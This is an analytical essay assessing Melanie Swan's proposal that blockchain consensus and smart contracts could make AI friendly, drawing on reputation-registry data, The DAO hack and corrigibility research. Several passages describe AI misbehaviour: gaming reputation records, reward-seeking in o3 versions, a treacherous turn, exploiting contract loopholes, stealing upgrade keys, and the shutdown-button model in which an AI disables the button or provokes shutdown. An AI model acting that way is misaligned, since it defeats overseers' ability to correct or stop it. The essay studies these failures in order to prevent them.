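# Melanie Swan's proposal to use blockchain consensus to make AI friendly

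## What Swan proposed and the ideas behind it

Melanie Swan, a writer on technology and its philosophy, argued in 2014 and 2015 that blockchains could make artificial intelligence "friendly". A blockchain is a shared ledger of transactions. Many computers each keep a copy, and they add new entries only under rules that all of them can check. Swan reasoned that any AI with its own goals would need to pay for things, prove its identity and gain access to resources, and would have to do much of this through transactions on a network. If the network refused transactions from agents with a bad record, an AI would have to behave well to achieve its goals.

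Swan makes the argument in the last chapter of *Blockchain: Blueprint for a New Economy*, which O'Reilly published in January 2015. Swan had founded the Institute for Blockchain Studies and was an affiliate scholar of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank with transhumanist sympathies. The book deals with the theoretical, philosophical and social impact of blockchain technology, and O'Reilly paired it with a technical manual, *Mastering Bitcoin*, that covered the engineering.

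The proposal joins cryptocurrency engineering with research on how to build a mind that is smarter than any human and benefits people. In 2014, the literature on such minds was small, and the two fields had little contact.

### How a blockchain reaches agreement

A digital signature proves that the owner of a digital coin authorised a payment, but it cannot stop the owner from signing the same coin over to two people, as the AI researcher Steve Omohundro explained in *Cryptocurrencies, Smart Contracts, and Artificial Intelligence* (2014). A bank prevents this by keeping the authoritative record of payments. In Bitcoin, which someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto described in 2008, thousands of computers keep the record instead, and their owners neither know nor trust one another. The main difficulty is getting those computers to agree on what happened and in what order, which they do through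 a procedure called the consensus mechanism.

In Bitcoin, a user signs a transaction with a private key and sends it to the network. Every full node (a computer that keeps and checks the whole ledger) checks that the signature matches the account and that the money has not already been spent, and drops the transaction if either check fails. Nodes called miners gather valid transactions into a block. They then race to find a number, called the nonce, that gives a result below a set target when they run it and the block together through a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable string of digits. No known method is better than repeated guessing, which uses electricity. The winner sends the block to the other nodes, which repeat all the checks. If the block passes, they add it to their copies of the ledger and the winner receives new bitcoins.

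Each block also contains the hash of the block before it, so anyone who alters an old entry must redo the work for that block and for every later one. When there are two versions of the history, nodes follow the one that took the most work.

A simple vote among the computers would use far less computation than this guessing, but Omohundro noted that a dishonest participant could create many copies of itself and outvote everyone else. This is called a Sybil attack. Mining defeats it by giving participants weight according to the computation they do. Nakamoto modelled an attack on the ledger as a race. Suppose an attacker holds a share *q* of the mining power, honest miners hold the rest, *p* = 1 − *q*, and the attacker's false version of the ledger is *z* blocks behind the true one. As long as *q* is smaller than *p*, the chance that the false version ever catches up is (*q*/*p*)^*z*, however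 many identities the attacker uses. If the attacker is six blocks behind, the chance is about two in a million with a tenth of the mining power and about six in a thousand with three tenths. With half or more, the attacker is certain to catch up eventually.

Ethereum, the best-known successor to Bitcoin, switched from mining to proof of stake in 2022. Participants now deposit currency instead of using electricity to mine. As with mining, creating false identities does not gain anyone more influence, since splitting a deposit among a thousand of them does not make it any bigger.

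Mining makes the ledger hard to rewrite, but anyone can still create an account in a moment by generating a new pair of keys. Bitcoin's nodes check signatures and balances but not the sender's character. A network of the kind Swan had in mind would need a further rule making a transaction depend on the sender's reputational standing, her term for the record of an agent's past conduct.

### Contracts and companies made of code

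A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out its terms automatically when its conditions are met. Nick Szabo proposed the idea in 1993, long before there was a network to run it on. Swan compares a smart contract to a vending machine, which releases the item every time someone puts in the money and makes a selection (the passage is among the extracts from the book that Goodreads has collected as *Blockchain Quotes*). Bitcoin allowed only modest contracts, such as a payment that needs the signatures of two people out of three. Ethereum, still new when Swan was writing, offered a general-purpose programming language, so in principle the ledger could run any agreement that a programmer could state exactly.

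The requirement to state things exactly is demanding. A contract that insures a farmer against bad weather, for example, needs weather data from outside the ledger. A service that supplies such data is called an oracle, and the contract is no more reliable than its oracle.

Omohundro describes a corporation as a set of contracts with investors, managers, employees, customers and suppliers. Automating all these contracts would produce a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, in which smart contracts control the rules and funds. It might buy and sell, or hire and fire contractors, with no human manager. Swan more often wrote of decentralized autonomous corporations, or DACs. *Blockchain Thinking* (2017), the online version of her December 2015 article in the IEEE magazine *Technology and Society*, lists the elements of a DAC's structure as a constitution posted openly on a blockchain,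 a need to raise funds, and an attempt to earn revenue by selling services.

DAOs matter to the proposal because they let software act in the economy and spend money, with no particular person accountable for it. In the second chapter of Swan's book, a series of headings under the general title "Increasingly Autonomous Smart Contracts" progresses from simple applications through DAOs and DACs to "self-bootstrapped" organizations. The chapter ends with a section called "The Blockchain as a Path to Artificial Intelligence". Judging by that order, Swan expected some AIs to develop on the blockchain itself, while others would be developed elsewhere and need to use it.

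### What Yudkowsky meant by Friendly AI

The word "friendly" comes from "Friendly AI", a term coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined it as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He meant the definition to also cover systems far beyond human ability, because he thought AIs might improve themselves past the human level very quickly.

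Taken alone, this defines friendly AI by its conduct. Yudkowsky wrote that the term implied no particular internal design, only outward behaviour that a human would roughly call friendly. Swan's description of friendly AI as "cooperative, moral players within a society" was therefore closer to the original wording than it might seem.

The gap is in the means of making AI friendly. Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because it might work well for a time and would then fail completely. He also assumed, as a precaution, that nobody can constrain an AI by force. He therefore focused on the AI's own goals, and most of his nearly book-length text is about their architecture. He proposed, among other things, that the AI should treat its highest goals as hypotheses about what friendliness is, and its programmers' statements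 as evidence on the question. Such an AI would have a reason to accept correction, whereas an AI with fixed goals would have a reason to defend them. It also wouldn't need instructions for every case. His stock example of failure was an AI that is given a hard mathematical problem and converts the whole Solar System into computing hardware to solve it. An AI that fully understood how people judge such things would need no special rule against this.

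Five years later Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, added a warning about confidence. Engineers can choose a design that they know will carry thirty tons, even though they cannot say whether an arbitrary structure would, and he wanted the same standard for minds. He thought people could survive not knowing how to build a friendly AI, as long as they knew they were ignorant. Catastrophe would most obviously come from builders who believed their AI would be friendly but had no detailed picture of the processes that would make it so.

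The wider field also understood Yudkowsky this way by the time Swan took up the term. In January 2013, Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* quoted the summary in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which said that designers should build friendliness in from the start and let AI systems develop under "checks and balances". Swan liked that phrase and applied it to blockchains, but her checks are outside the AI, in the network it has to deal with. Below, "Friendly AI" in Yudkowsky's sense means an AI whose own goals are good for humanity and stay so as it grows more capable, while Swan's looser sense covers any AI that acts as a cooperative and moral member of a society. According to LessWrong's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, researchers replaced the term with "AI alignment" from around 2015, the year of Swan's book.

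### How the claim changed from text to text

Swan made the argument in a November 2014 essay published on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). It begins by listing the minds that might one day share the world: enhanced humans, human-machine hybrids, uploaded minds, simulated brains and advanced learning algorithms. All of them would be on communications networks and would want transactions carried out. Swan then wrote, tentatively, that consensus models "could possibly enforce friendly AI". A paragraph later, she claimed more firmly that any transaction an intelligent agent cares about "will require" some form of access or authentication that the network grants only to agents in good standing. The mechanism depends on this second claim, because an AI that can get what it needs elsewhere has no reason to protect its reputation on the ledger.

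The essay ends with a theory of information that explains why Swan expected so much from consensus. She ranked raw data lowest, then data that people in a social network have recommended, then data that a blockchain has confirmed, which she described as carrying a crowd's vote on its quality. This overstates what mining does. Miners and nodes settle whether a transaction obeys the rules and where it belongs in the order of events. They do not vote on whether a statement is true, let alone whether the agent behind it is benevolent. A blockchain can faithfully record such judgements only after someone has made them.

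In December 2014 Swan gave a talk under the title "Blockchain-Enforced Friendly AI", with no "possibly" in it. The book followed in January. Its seventh and last chapter, "Conclusion", has a single main heading, "The Blockchain Is an Information Technology", and five subheadings:

- Blockchain AI: Consensus as the Mechanism to Foster "Friendly" AI
- Large Possibility Space for Intelligence
- Only Friendly AIs Are Able to Get Their Transactions Executed
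- Smart Contract Advocates on Behalf of Digital Intelligence
- Blockchain Consensus Increases the Information Resolution of the Universe

The second and third of these repeat headings from the November essay, and this section and those below use the essay's wording of the transaction argument. The subheading on smart contract advocates, which concerns programs that would look after the interests of digital minds, has no counterpart in the essay. The friendly AI argument comes in the chapter after Chapter 6, "Limitations". Chapter 6 covers technical challenges, business models, scandals, government regulation and privacy, and none of its headings mentions AI.

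In the book, Swan restored some caution by calling the blockchain "possibly the mechanism we have been waiting for" to usher in an era of friendly machine intelligence. The November 2014 version of the sentence did not include "possibly". The boldest claim appeared in the same month as the book, in an article with Nam Huynh in the cryptocurrency outlet Cointelegraph, which said that the blockchain "solves the Friendly AI problem".

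Swan was more modest in her answer to the 2015 Edge Question, the literary agent John Brockman's yearly survey of scientists and writers, which that year was about machines that think. She proposed blockchains as the basis of a social contract between humans and machines, but said they were perhaps not a full answer to the problem of friendly AI.

The magazine article of December 2015 has the most developed version of the proposal. The article is mainly about thinking as a blockchain process, with memories on a ledger and the brain as a DAC, and discusses Friendly AI in two paragraphs near the end. Swan called the blockchain, "perhaps for the first time", a credible model of checks and balances by which Friendly AI could come about. She gave four reasons. Blockchains are code, which machines can read; the code is public, so anyone can inspect what an AI is doing; it cannot change once it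 is running; and, most important in her view, consensus could enforce cooperative behaviour through reputation. This version also has the oddest mixture of confidence and caution. Swan wrote "could require" where she had written "will require" in the IEET essay, which makes the claim more defensible, but she also wrote that blockchains "might" be "the perfect venue" for developing Friendly AI responsibly.

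Near the beginning of the same Technology and Society article, Swan described the whole piece as highly speculative and said that it does not consider the "immediate feasibility, appropriateness, or impact" of what it proposes. For household devices that keep a shared ledger, she listed the risks of viruses, hackers, collusion between the groups of devices that confirm each other's transactions, and a toaster that sells pictures to a gossip site after its ethics module breaks down. Collusion among the parties that confirm transactions would be just as serious in a network meant to restrain AIs, but she did not discuss it in the two paragraphs on Friendly AI.

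Swan was still presenting the idea in slides from August 2016. Over those two years, her confidence varied with the occasion and had little to do with evidence. Neither the 2014 essay nor the 2015 magazine article reports an experiment or a prototype, or gives a formula for computing an agent's standing. The fairest version to test is therefore the hedged one, that a consensus network could give AIs a strong reason to cooperate under conditions Swan did not spell out. The word "solves" comes from the Cointelegraph article, and nothing in the longer texts supports it.

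## How a reputation check on transactions is meant to make AI behave

Swan argued that an AI with its own goals would need access to resources, proof of its identity and a way to buy and sell. In an April 2015 post on the IEET site, she added that it would need to raise funds, enter into contracts and offer services. If the network executes such transactions only for agents with good reputations, the AI has to behave well whatever its goals are.

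A reputation check is attractive because nobody needs to look inside the AI or know whose it is. Swan wanted agents to stay pseudonymous, with only a record of their conduct attached to their keys.

Part of the forecast has come true, since AI agents now pay for things over blockchains. Zhang, Luo and Kate report in *AgentValve* (2026) that x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web service while requesting it, processed more than 160 million payments by agents in the year before June 2026. But an AI that needs a network does not necessarily need one that checks its reputation. It could use its owner's bank account, persuade a person to act for it, steal a password, or move to a blockchain that checks only signatures and balances.

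Swan conceded in the April 2015 post that there were "some objections to this argument" but did not name them. She relied instead on the claim that blockchains are a system of checks and balances that "could potentially encourage certain kinds of behavior". The strength of these incentives depends on who judges an agent's conduct and what the agent loses if the verdict is unfavorable.

### Who judges an agent's conduct

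Checking signatures and balances does not reveal whether the sender lied to a customer. A payment for stolen data is valid if the account that signs it has enough money. Swan's texts obscure this gap by using "bonafide" in two senses. In the Technology and Society article, miners confirm that transactions are "bonafide", meaning valid, while "bonafide players" are those who are not malicious. The April 2015 post combines the two senses in its claim that the consensus "only validates and records bonafide transactions from 'good' agents".

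The reputation check could be built into the consensus rules, so that every node rejects any block containing a transaction from an agent with poor standing. Such an agent would be unable to deal with anyone on the network. But all the nodes must arrive at the same score, so the score must be calculated by a fixed formula from data already on the ledger. Alternatively, the check could be a public record that each seller, lender or smart contract may consult before dealing with an agent. This is much easier to build, but an agent with a terrible record could still deal with anyone who doesn't consult it.

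Under either design, an agent's reputation depends on somebody's judgement, most naturally that of its customers. Customers can judge whether they got what they paid for, but their ratings don't show whether the agent is good for anyone else. A client who hires an agent to break into a competitor's systems will rate it highly if it does the job well, and the competitor can't rate it because they weren't party to the deal. Letting everyone rate every agent would allow the competitor to object, but it would also allow liars to submit ratings.

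The same difficulty affects Swan's claim that consensus data carries a "crowd-voted confirmation of quality". Swan (2015) went further in the January essay *Blockchain Consensus Models Increase the Information Resolution of the Universe*, writing that a populace stands behind the "quality, accuracy, and truth value" of such data and crediting the verdict to "a formal structure of intelligent agent experts". But if a laboratory signs a false test result and sends it to a blockchain, every copy of the ledger will contain the same false result. The ledger's permanence helps a reputation system because an agent cannot pay to have a bad rating deleted, but it also preserves false ratings.

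### Malicious agents that act well

A malicious AI could pretend to be good. Swan anticipated this in the November 2014 IEET essay and argued that it doesn't matter, since malicious and honest players alike behave well because of the reputation requirement. In the Technology and Society article she compared this to the "often-productive existence of sociopaths in human society". The argument has some merit, because a would-be fraudster who never finds fraud worthwhile treats customers just as an honest trader does.

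How much protection this gives depends on the sums involved, which a simple repeated game can show. The game is an illustration and does not come from Swan. Let good standing be worth *b* to an agent in each period, and let the agent value each period at a fraction *d* of the one before. Once, it gets a chance to cheat for a gain of *G*. The network catches it with probability *p* and, if so, shuts it out for good from the next period on. Being shut out costs the agent *db* + *d*²*b* + *d*³*b* and so on, which adds up to *db*/(1 − *d*). If it cares only about its own payoff, it refrains from cheating only when

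*G* ≤ *p* × *d* × *b* / (1 − *d*).

With *b* = 1, *d* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.5, future standing is worth 19 and the limit is 9.5, so the agent turns down a gain of 9 but takes a gain of 10. Swan is right that the agent's motives make no difference when the gain is below the limit.

Certain detection would raise the limit to 19. For a more patient agent, with *d* = 0.99, the limit would be 49.5 even with detection at one half. But a large enough gain would always exceed the limit. This may be tolerable in ordinary trade, because people can keep each deal small. It is a much bigger problem with an AI that might one day be able to seize a great deal of money or computing power, or the network itself. If it seized the network, *p* would fall to zero, because nobody would be left to impose the penalty. A long clean record offers little reassurance, since a malicious agent waiting for its chance would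 have built up the same record.

The limit also shrinks if the agent can get some of the same benefit outside the network, because *b* measures only the advantage of being inside over being outside. If the agent could get 0.8 outside for every 1 it gets inside, *b* falls from 1 to 0.2 and the limit drops from 9.5 to 1.9.

Easily replaced identities do even more damage. Suppose an agent can pay 2 to replace a ruined identity at once with another of equal standing. An agent that is caught then loses 2 instead of 19, and the limit falls to 1. Pseudonymity makes this harder to prevent, because the network cannot distinguish a newcomer from an old offender with new keys. The network could make all newcomers start with the lowest standing and build it up. Offenders would then lose more by starting over, but honest newcomers would face the same burden.

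The game also assumes that the record reflects conduct, but an AI that gains from a good record has a reason to improve the record itself rather than its conduct. Training can instil a similar habit. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that, over a training run without safety training, versions of OpenAI's o3 model increasingly favoured what they believed their grader rewarded over what users or developers wanted.

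### ERC-8004, a reputation registry in use

The nearest thing to a real test of Swan's idea is ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard whose registries for AI agents have been live since 29 January 2026. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) was designed to help agents from different organisations find each other and decide whom to trust, not to test Swan's idea. An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a description of its services. A reputation registry records ratings, and a validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work.

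Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a public record that others may consult, but it cannot block anyone. Its later text calls payments "orthogonal" to the protocol, so an agent with a very low score can still pay and receive money. The designers also did not expect ratings to provide much security on their own. They wanted security in proportion to the value at risk, from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis, with stronger checks than customer feedback available for the serious cases. This fits the repeated game, in which reputation deters bad behavior only up to a limit.

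In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and reputation entry on three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026, along with the files those entries linked to and payment data. They found 173,473 registrations and about 155,000 ratings. The validation registry was not yet running on any of the three blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
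|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as suspect | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal of suspect reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
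| Median cost of lifting an agent's average to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registrations were placeholders. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000, which their owners created in under eight hours on launch day. Of these, 7,856 had no link to a description, and Liu could retrieve and read the description of only 72. A single address had written 645 of the 980 ratings.

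Xiong and colleagues checked whether the ratings lacked evidence simply because real customers hadn't bothered to attach a receipt. On Base, they found that only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar transfer that x402 payments there use. To find suspect reviewers, they traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer and grouped reviewers with a common source. A common source is only circumstantial evidence, since a company might fund accounts for genuine users. But the largest groups also left the same scores and labels on one agent after another, which looks much more like automation than people giving their opinions.

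The contract's only rule against self-promotion is that an agent's owner or operator cannot rate it, which they can get round by opening another account. The August 2025 draft was stricter, requiring an agent to authorise a client to leave feedback when accepting the client's task. That would have stopped strangers from leaving feedback, though an owner could still have authorised other accounts of their own.

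An agent with *n* ratings averaging *m* out of 100 needs *n*(90 − *m*)/10 more ratings of 100, rounded up, to raise its average to 90. For example, an agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs two. The median agent on each of the three chains needed only one, which cost a few cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. On Base, the median amount of money an agent had received was 259 times that cost.

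The registry accepts ratings up to 10^38, positive or negative, rather than capping them at 100, so one rating of about −155,000 would bring the most-reviewed agent, with 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, down to zero. This matters more for Swan's proposal than for ERC-8004, because under her proposal a bad score would shut an agent out of the economy, and anyone who could fake one could shut out an honest competitor for pennies. The registry also shows that consensus has little to do with quality. On Base it held 730 "ratings" above 100 that were labelled as revenues, and all were valid transactions.

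The standard warns against averaging everyone's ratings and requires users to choose whose ratings to count. A user with a good list of reviewers could do much better than these figures suggest. But someone has to work out which reviewers are trustworthy, and Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to do this had not yet appeared.

More recent counts show no sign that the problem has gone away. Around the start of December 2026, *Rating changes*, from the monitoring site ASPERN, counted 911,582 ratings, and ten addresses had written 34% of them. Of the 236,802 agents with any rating, 92% had exactly one rater.

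Agents' reputations are also split across many networks. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) covers 26 networks and finds that BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but 2% of the feedback, while Base had about a tenth of the identities and 79% of the feedback. When Xiong and colleagues compared the scores of agents registered on several chains, they found no significant correlation. An agent with a bad reputation on one chain can operate on another with a clean record. It may even be able to buy an established reputation, because, as *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) points out, an ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token, and the ratings stay with the token's number when it is sold.

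All this is evidence against one design, with free entry, unsupported ratings and no enforcement. A stricter system might do better. But the data undermine the hope that putting reputations on a blockchain would by itself make them reliable.

### Limiting what false identities can gain

Some repairs keep the score and try to improve it. Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a payment or task, replacing the average with a median, and limiting the combined influence of accounts with the same funder. They also recommend making influence cost more as the value at stake rises, for example by having reviewers put down a deposit that they lose if a dispute goes against them. Chard (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, takes a similar approach with Cairn, a platform on which agents rate the tools and services they use and attach evidence. Cairn gives less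 weight to old reports and scores conservatively when there are few reports.

Zhang and colleagues drop the public score. In AgentValve, their payment protocol, trust is a limited amount of money that one agent is prepared to risk on another. A payment goes through only if one or more chains of trust from payer to payee together have enough unused capacity to cover it. The smart contract reserves that capacity when it makes the payment. If the payer is satisfied, the contract releases the capacity and adds new trust from payer to payee. If the payer complains, the capacity is permanently lost.

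Suppose two honest agents each trust a fraudster up to 10. The fraudster can create thousands of false identities that trust each other up to 1,000, but every payment from an honest agent still has to cross one of the two original links, so honest agents never have more than 20 at risk at once. A new seller can obtain initial trust by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it receives. An identity that costs 2 can therefore be used to steal no more than 2 at first, which removes the profit from starting again under a new identity.

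AgentValve is closer to Swan's proposal than ERC-8004 is, because its contract refuses transactions. Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network of 1,055 accounts derived from Ethereum transactions, to which they added as many as 10,000 false identities. With a simple count of good ratings, the money at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities, while under AgentValve it stayed the same. This result follows from the design, so the experiment mainly confirms that the program works as intended. The finding that these protections also block many payments is more informative. In a sample of 100 payments on the same network, 44 had too little trust behind them to go through by any route, and the system let through only half even with the most generous limits on routes. On larger and denser artificial networks, almost all payments succeeded.

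AgentValve also depends on a set of honest accounts, the "TrustRoots", from which all trust originates. Someone has to choose them, which brings back a little of the central authority that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the cap limits losses at a given moment but not over time. A patient fraudster can do honest work, accumulate trust and then cheat on a larger scale. If buyers don't notice before the deadline for complaints, the contract releases the reserved trust and the fraudster can cheat again.

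Still, capping the gain is better than threatening exclusion because it works even on an agent that doesn't care about its future. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) argues for the same principle under the name "bounded autonomy", in which agents should act within mandates from a person or institution that remains accountable. But AgentValve can cap only what it can count, which is the money buyers might lose to sellers. If an agent pays honestly for a service and then uses it to harm someone outside the deal, both parties may be satisfied, and the contract will increase the trust between them.

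## Smart contracts as fixed rules and as guardians for AI

A reputation check is based on an AI's past conduct, but Swan also proposed setting an AI's rules in advance by writing them into smart contracts. She argued in the Technology and Society article that such code is machine-readable, open to inspection and unchangeable once it is running. People cannot break a smart contract or comply only when it suits them, as they can with an ordinary contract, because the code carries out the terms regardless.

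A smart contract can enforce its rules only on what it controls. If a contract holds an AI's money and releases at most $100 a day, the AI can't get more by persuasion, as it might from a human treasurer. But the contract can't stop the AI from sending a misleading email, even if one of its clauses forbids deception, because the email never passes through the contract.

### Goals written as formulas

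Swan wanted contracts to hold an AI's goals as well as its limits. Each AI would have a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes so that the AI can choose the action with the highest expected score. Its developers would pick variables such as economic sustainability, learning and equanimity, decide how they relate to each other, and find a way to measure them. For a human, her most basic example was

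0.33 Sleep + 0.33 Work + 0.33 Play,

with phones and wearable devices recording the time spent on each. She meant it as a sketch of a balanced day, and wanted a fuller version to cover the quality of a person's experience and its variation over longer periods.

Taken literally, the formula doesn't reward balance. If sleep, work and play fill the day, their hours always add up to 24, so the score is 7.92 whether someone sleeps for eight hours or for all 24. Multiplying the hours would work better, since eight hours of each gives 512 and a day without play gives zero. But an agent trying to maximise that score could still tamper with the phone's records. Swan also suggested taking the coefficients from how the person actually spends the day, but the formula would then describe their habits, good or bad.

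*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a case of this kind of failure in real hardware. In a 2002 experiment, an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of its solutions instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. Soares and colleagues expected generally intelligent systems to be far better at finding solutions that meet a goal as stated but defeat its purpose.

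Writing even a perfect formula into a smart contract would not change the tendencies of today's AI systems, because they acquire those tendencies through training. A contract could calculate a score and pay the AI accordingly, but the AI would care about the score only as far as it wanted the money.

Swan responded to uncertainty about goals by proposing to try out many of them. Developers could use a blockchain as an "AI sandbox", a test environment for running AIs with different combinations of abilities and ethics. A shared ledger would suit the record-keeping, because nobody could quietly delete the failures, but it is less suited to the experiments themselves. A sandbox normally cuts a program off from the outside world, whereas a public blockchain is open to everyone and carries real money, so developers would need a private one. They would also have to allow for what the philosopher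 Nick Bostrom called a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves as they want only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction.

### What the public can and cannot inspect

Swan wrote that because the code is public, "it is known what the AI is doing". That would hold for a simple AI that ran entirely as a smart contract. But a modern neural network consists of billions of numbers set by training, none of which shows what the network will do next. It also has to run outside the blockchain, because every full node repeats every contract's computations, and doing this for a large network would take an enormous amount of computing power. Swan's plan for uploaded minds would likewise keep the files in secure storage elsewhere and use the blockchain to record who owned them and where to find them.

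A developer could publish a hash of the network's weights on the ledger. Anyone with a copy of the network could then confirm that nobody had swapped it for another. But nobody could tell from the hash how the network would respond to a new request. The ledger would also show the AI's payments, but not the reasons for them.

Another drawback of public code is that attackers can read it too. Ethereum's users learned this about 18 months after Swan's book came out.

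### The failure of The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund made of smart contracts on Ethereum. Strangers pooled their money in it and voted on which ventures to back. It had no managers, executives or board of directors, and it quickly raised about $160 million in 2016, as the law professor Adam Kolber recounts in *How Blockchains Increase Artificial Responsibility*.

Many people inspected the code. The computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer and two colleagues found several weaknesses and published a call for a moratorium in May. Another colleague had warned about this type of bug as early as August 2014. Three weeks after the call, an attacker drained about $60 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*, compares the flaw to a cash machine that hands over money before deducting it from the account. The attacker kept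 withdrawing ether before the contract updated the balance, and ended up with 5% of all ether.

No central authority could take the money back. Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork*, on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, that neither the foundation nor any other single body could decide what to do, and that no decision was the right one. The developers offered new software containing a one-off exception to the rules and let users and miners decide whether to run it. On 20 July the exception moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract, from which investors could reclaim it. The ether came from two contracts, one holding the attacker's takings and the other holding ether that defenders had moved to safety. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85% of miners adopted the change. Some objectors kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, which still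 exists but is worth far less than 1% as much as Ethereum.

So the people who run a blockchain can change its contents if enough of them agree. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about AI, because people can overrule a contract in an emergency. But in this case, doing so took about a month and split the network. It also worked only because the ether was still in contracts on the ledger. If an AI had used that month to steal medical records or damage a power station, no vote among miners could have undone the harm.

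Some purists opposed the rescue, arguing that the code was the whole contract and the attacker had merely withdrawn money on the agreed terms. Kolber's longer treatment, *Not-So-Smart Blockchain Contracts and Artificial Responsibility* (2018), rejects this argument because code does not capture everything the parties agreed to. Swan's article relies on the purists' slogan, "code is law", which would be dangerous if applied to an AI. An AI that exploited a loophole in its contract would be doing what the attacker did, and anyone who accepted the slogan would have no grounds to object.

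Loopholes are also getting easier to find. Mansouri reported in *AI Smart Contract Audit* in November 2026 that the typical AI agent found 45% of the serious bugs that human auditors had found in contracts written in Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, up from 23% in June. Mansouri's employer, Dedaub, sells human audits, so it has no obvious reason to overstate how well AI performs. Developers can use the same tools before they release a contract, which should make new contracts safer. But if nobody can change a contract after its release, newer tools can help attackers find its flaws without helping developers fix them. An AI that the contract is meant to restrain also has a motive to look for those flaws.

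### Keeping the power to correct an AI

Soares and colleagues took the opposite approach in work they presented at a workshop in January 2015, the month Swan's book appeared. They call an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, including by changing its goals or switching it off. They reason that the more complex a goal is, the less likely programmers are to specify it perfectly at the first attempt. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that even a correctly stated goal may need revising, because the AI may generalize wrongly from its training examples to new situations or its developers may change their minds about what they want.

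People can usually correct a faulty program by stopping it and rewriting it. Soares and colleagues feared losing that ability once AIs became capable enough to resist. With an unchangeable contract, people would give it up voluntarily, even though the contract has no intelligence. Swan did not settle whether an AI's goals should be fixed, since in the same article she recommended blockchains as a good place to "fine-tune" them, which is impossible if they are fixed from the start.

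Kolber's objection is about control. He thinks people who fear intelligent machines are really afraid of machines controlling important things. He calls such control "artificial responsibility" when people have little opportunity to veto it or take it back. Bitcoin has almost no intelligence but a great deal of artificial responsibility, because it moves billions of dollars with nobody in charge. He also imagines automated hotels that lock out their guests and self-driving cars that drive off bridges. By this measure, Swan's proposal would restrain an AI by giving control to another machine that is harder to switch off.

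This problem is more serious when the contract controls more. If the $100-a-day limit is too strict, the AI runs short of money and its owner has to send more another way. A fixed rule that narrow could be well worth having because nobody can argue with it. A contract that defined an AI's purpose, or decided whether the AI could access a hospital's systems, would be much harder to justify.

Defenders of smart contracts can reply that a contract need not be permanent. Programmers often split it into a small contract called a proxy, which holds the money and receives users' requests, and a second contract, which contains the actual rules. Someone with the right key can later point the proxy at a replacement for the second contract. But *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compiles 541 real attacks from 2020 to 2026, and only 153 of them involved a contract with a proxy. Those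 153 attacks also show that being able to repair a contract doesn't guarantee that anyone will repair it in time.

An upgrade procedure gives someone power over the contract again. Whoever has the key can rewrite any rule, including the ones that protect other people, and an AI could try to escape its contract by stealing the key or persuading its holder. Requiring three signatures out of five would make this harder, as would a public waiting period before each change, although a week's delay would also leave a known flaw open for a week. Letting holders of a digital token vote on changes would avoid putting a small group in charge, but a rich enough AI could buy enough tokens to control the vote.

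The power to pause a smart contract is less dangerous than the power to rewrite it, because someone who can only pause it cannot take the money or change the terms. But pausing the contract doesn't stop the AI, which keeps running on its own computers. If the developers also build a stop button into the AI, they have to make sure the AI has no incentive to prevent them from using it.

Soares and colleagues used a simple model to show why this is difficult. An AI chooses an action, its programmers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the AI acts again. Its utility function rewards it for doing its job if they leave the button alone and for shutting down if they press it. Suppose the job is worth 10 to the AI, shutting down is worth 0, and the programmers are as likely to press the button as not. An AI that doesn't interfere gets 5 on average. If disabling the button reduces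 its total by only 1, it gets 9 by doing so, and it will disable the button. If the reward for shutting down is raised to 20, leaving the decision to the programmers is worth 15 on average, but provoking them into pressing the button is worth 20, and the AI might do that by doing something harmful.

Setting both rewards at 10 removes both temptations in this example. But Soares and colleagues also wanted the AI to build new agents only if those agents would obey the button too, and no proposal they examined met all their requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* reports little progress since then on goals that are both useful and corrigible. Adding a stop clause to a smart contract does not solve this problem.

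### Contracts that protect digital minds

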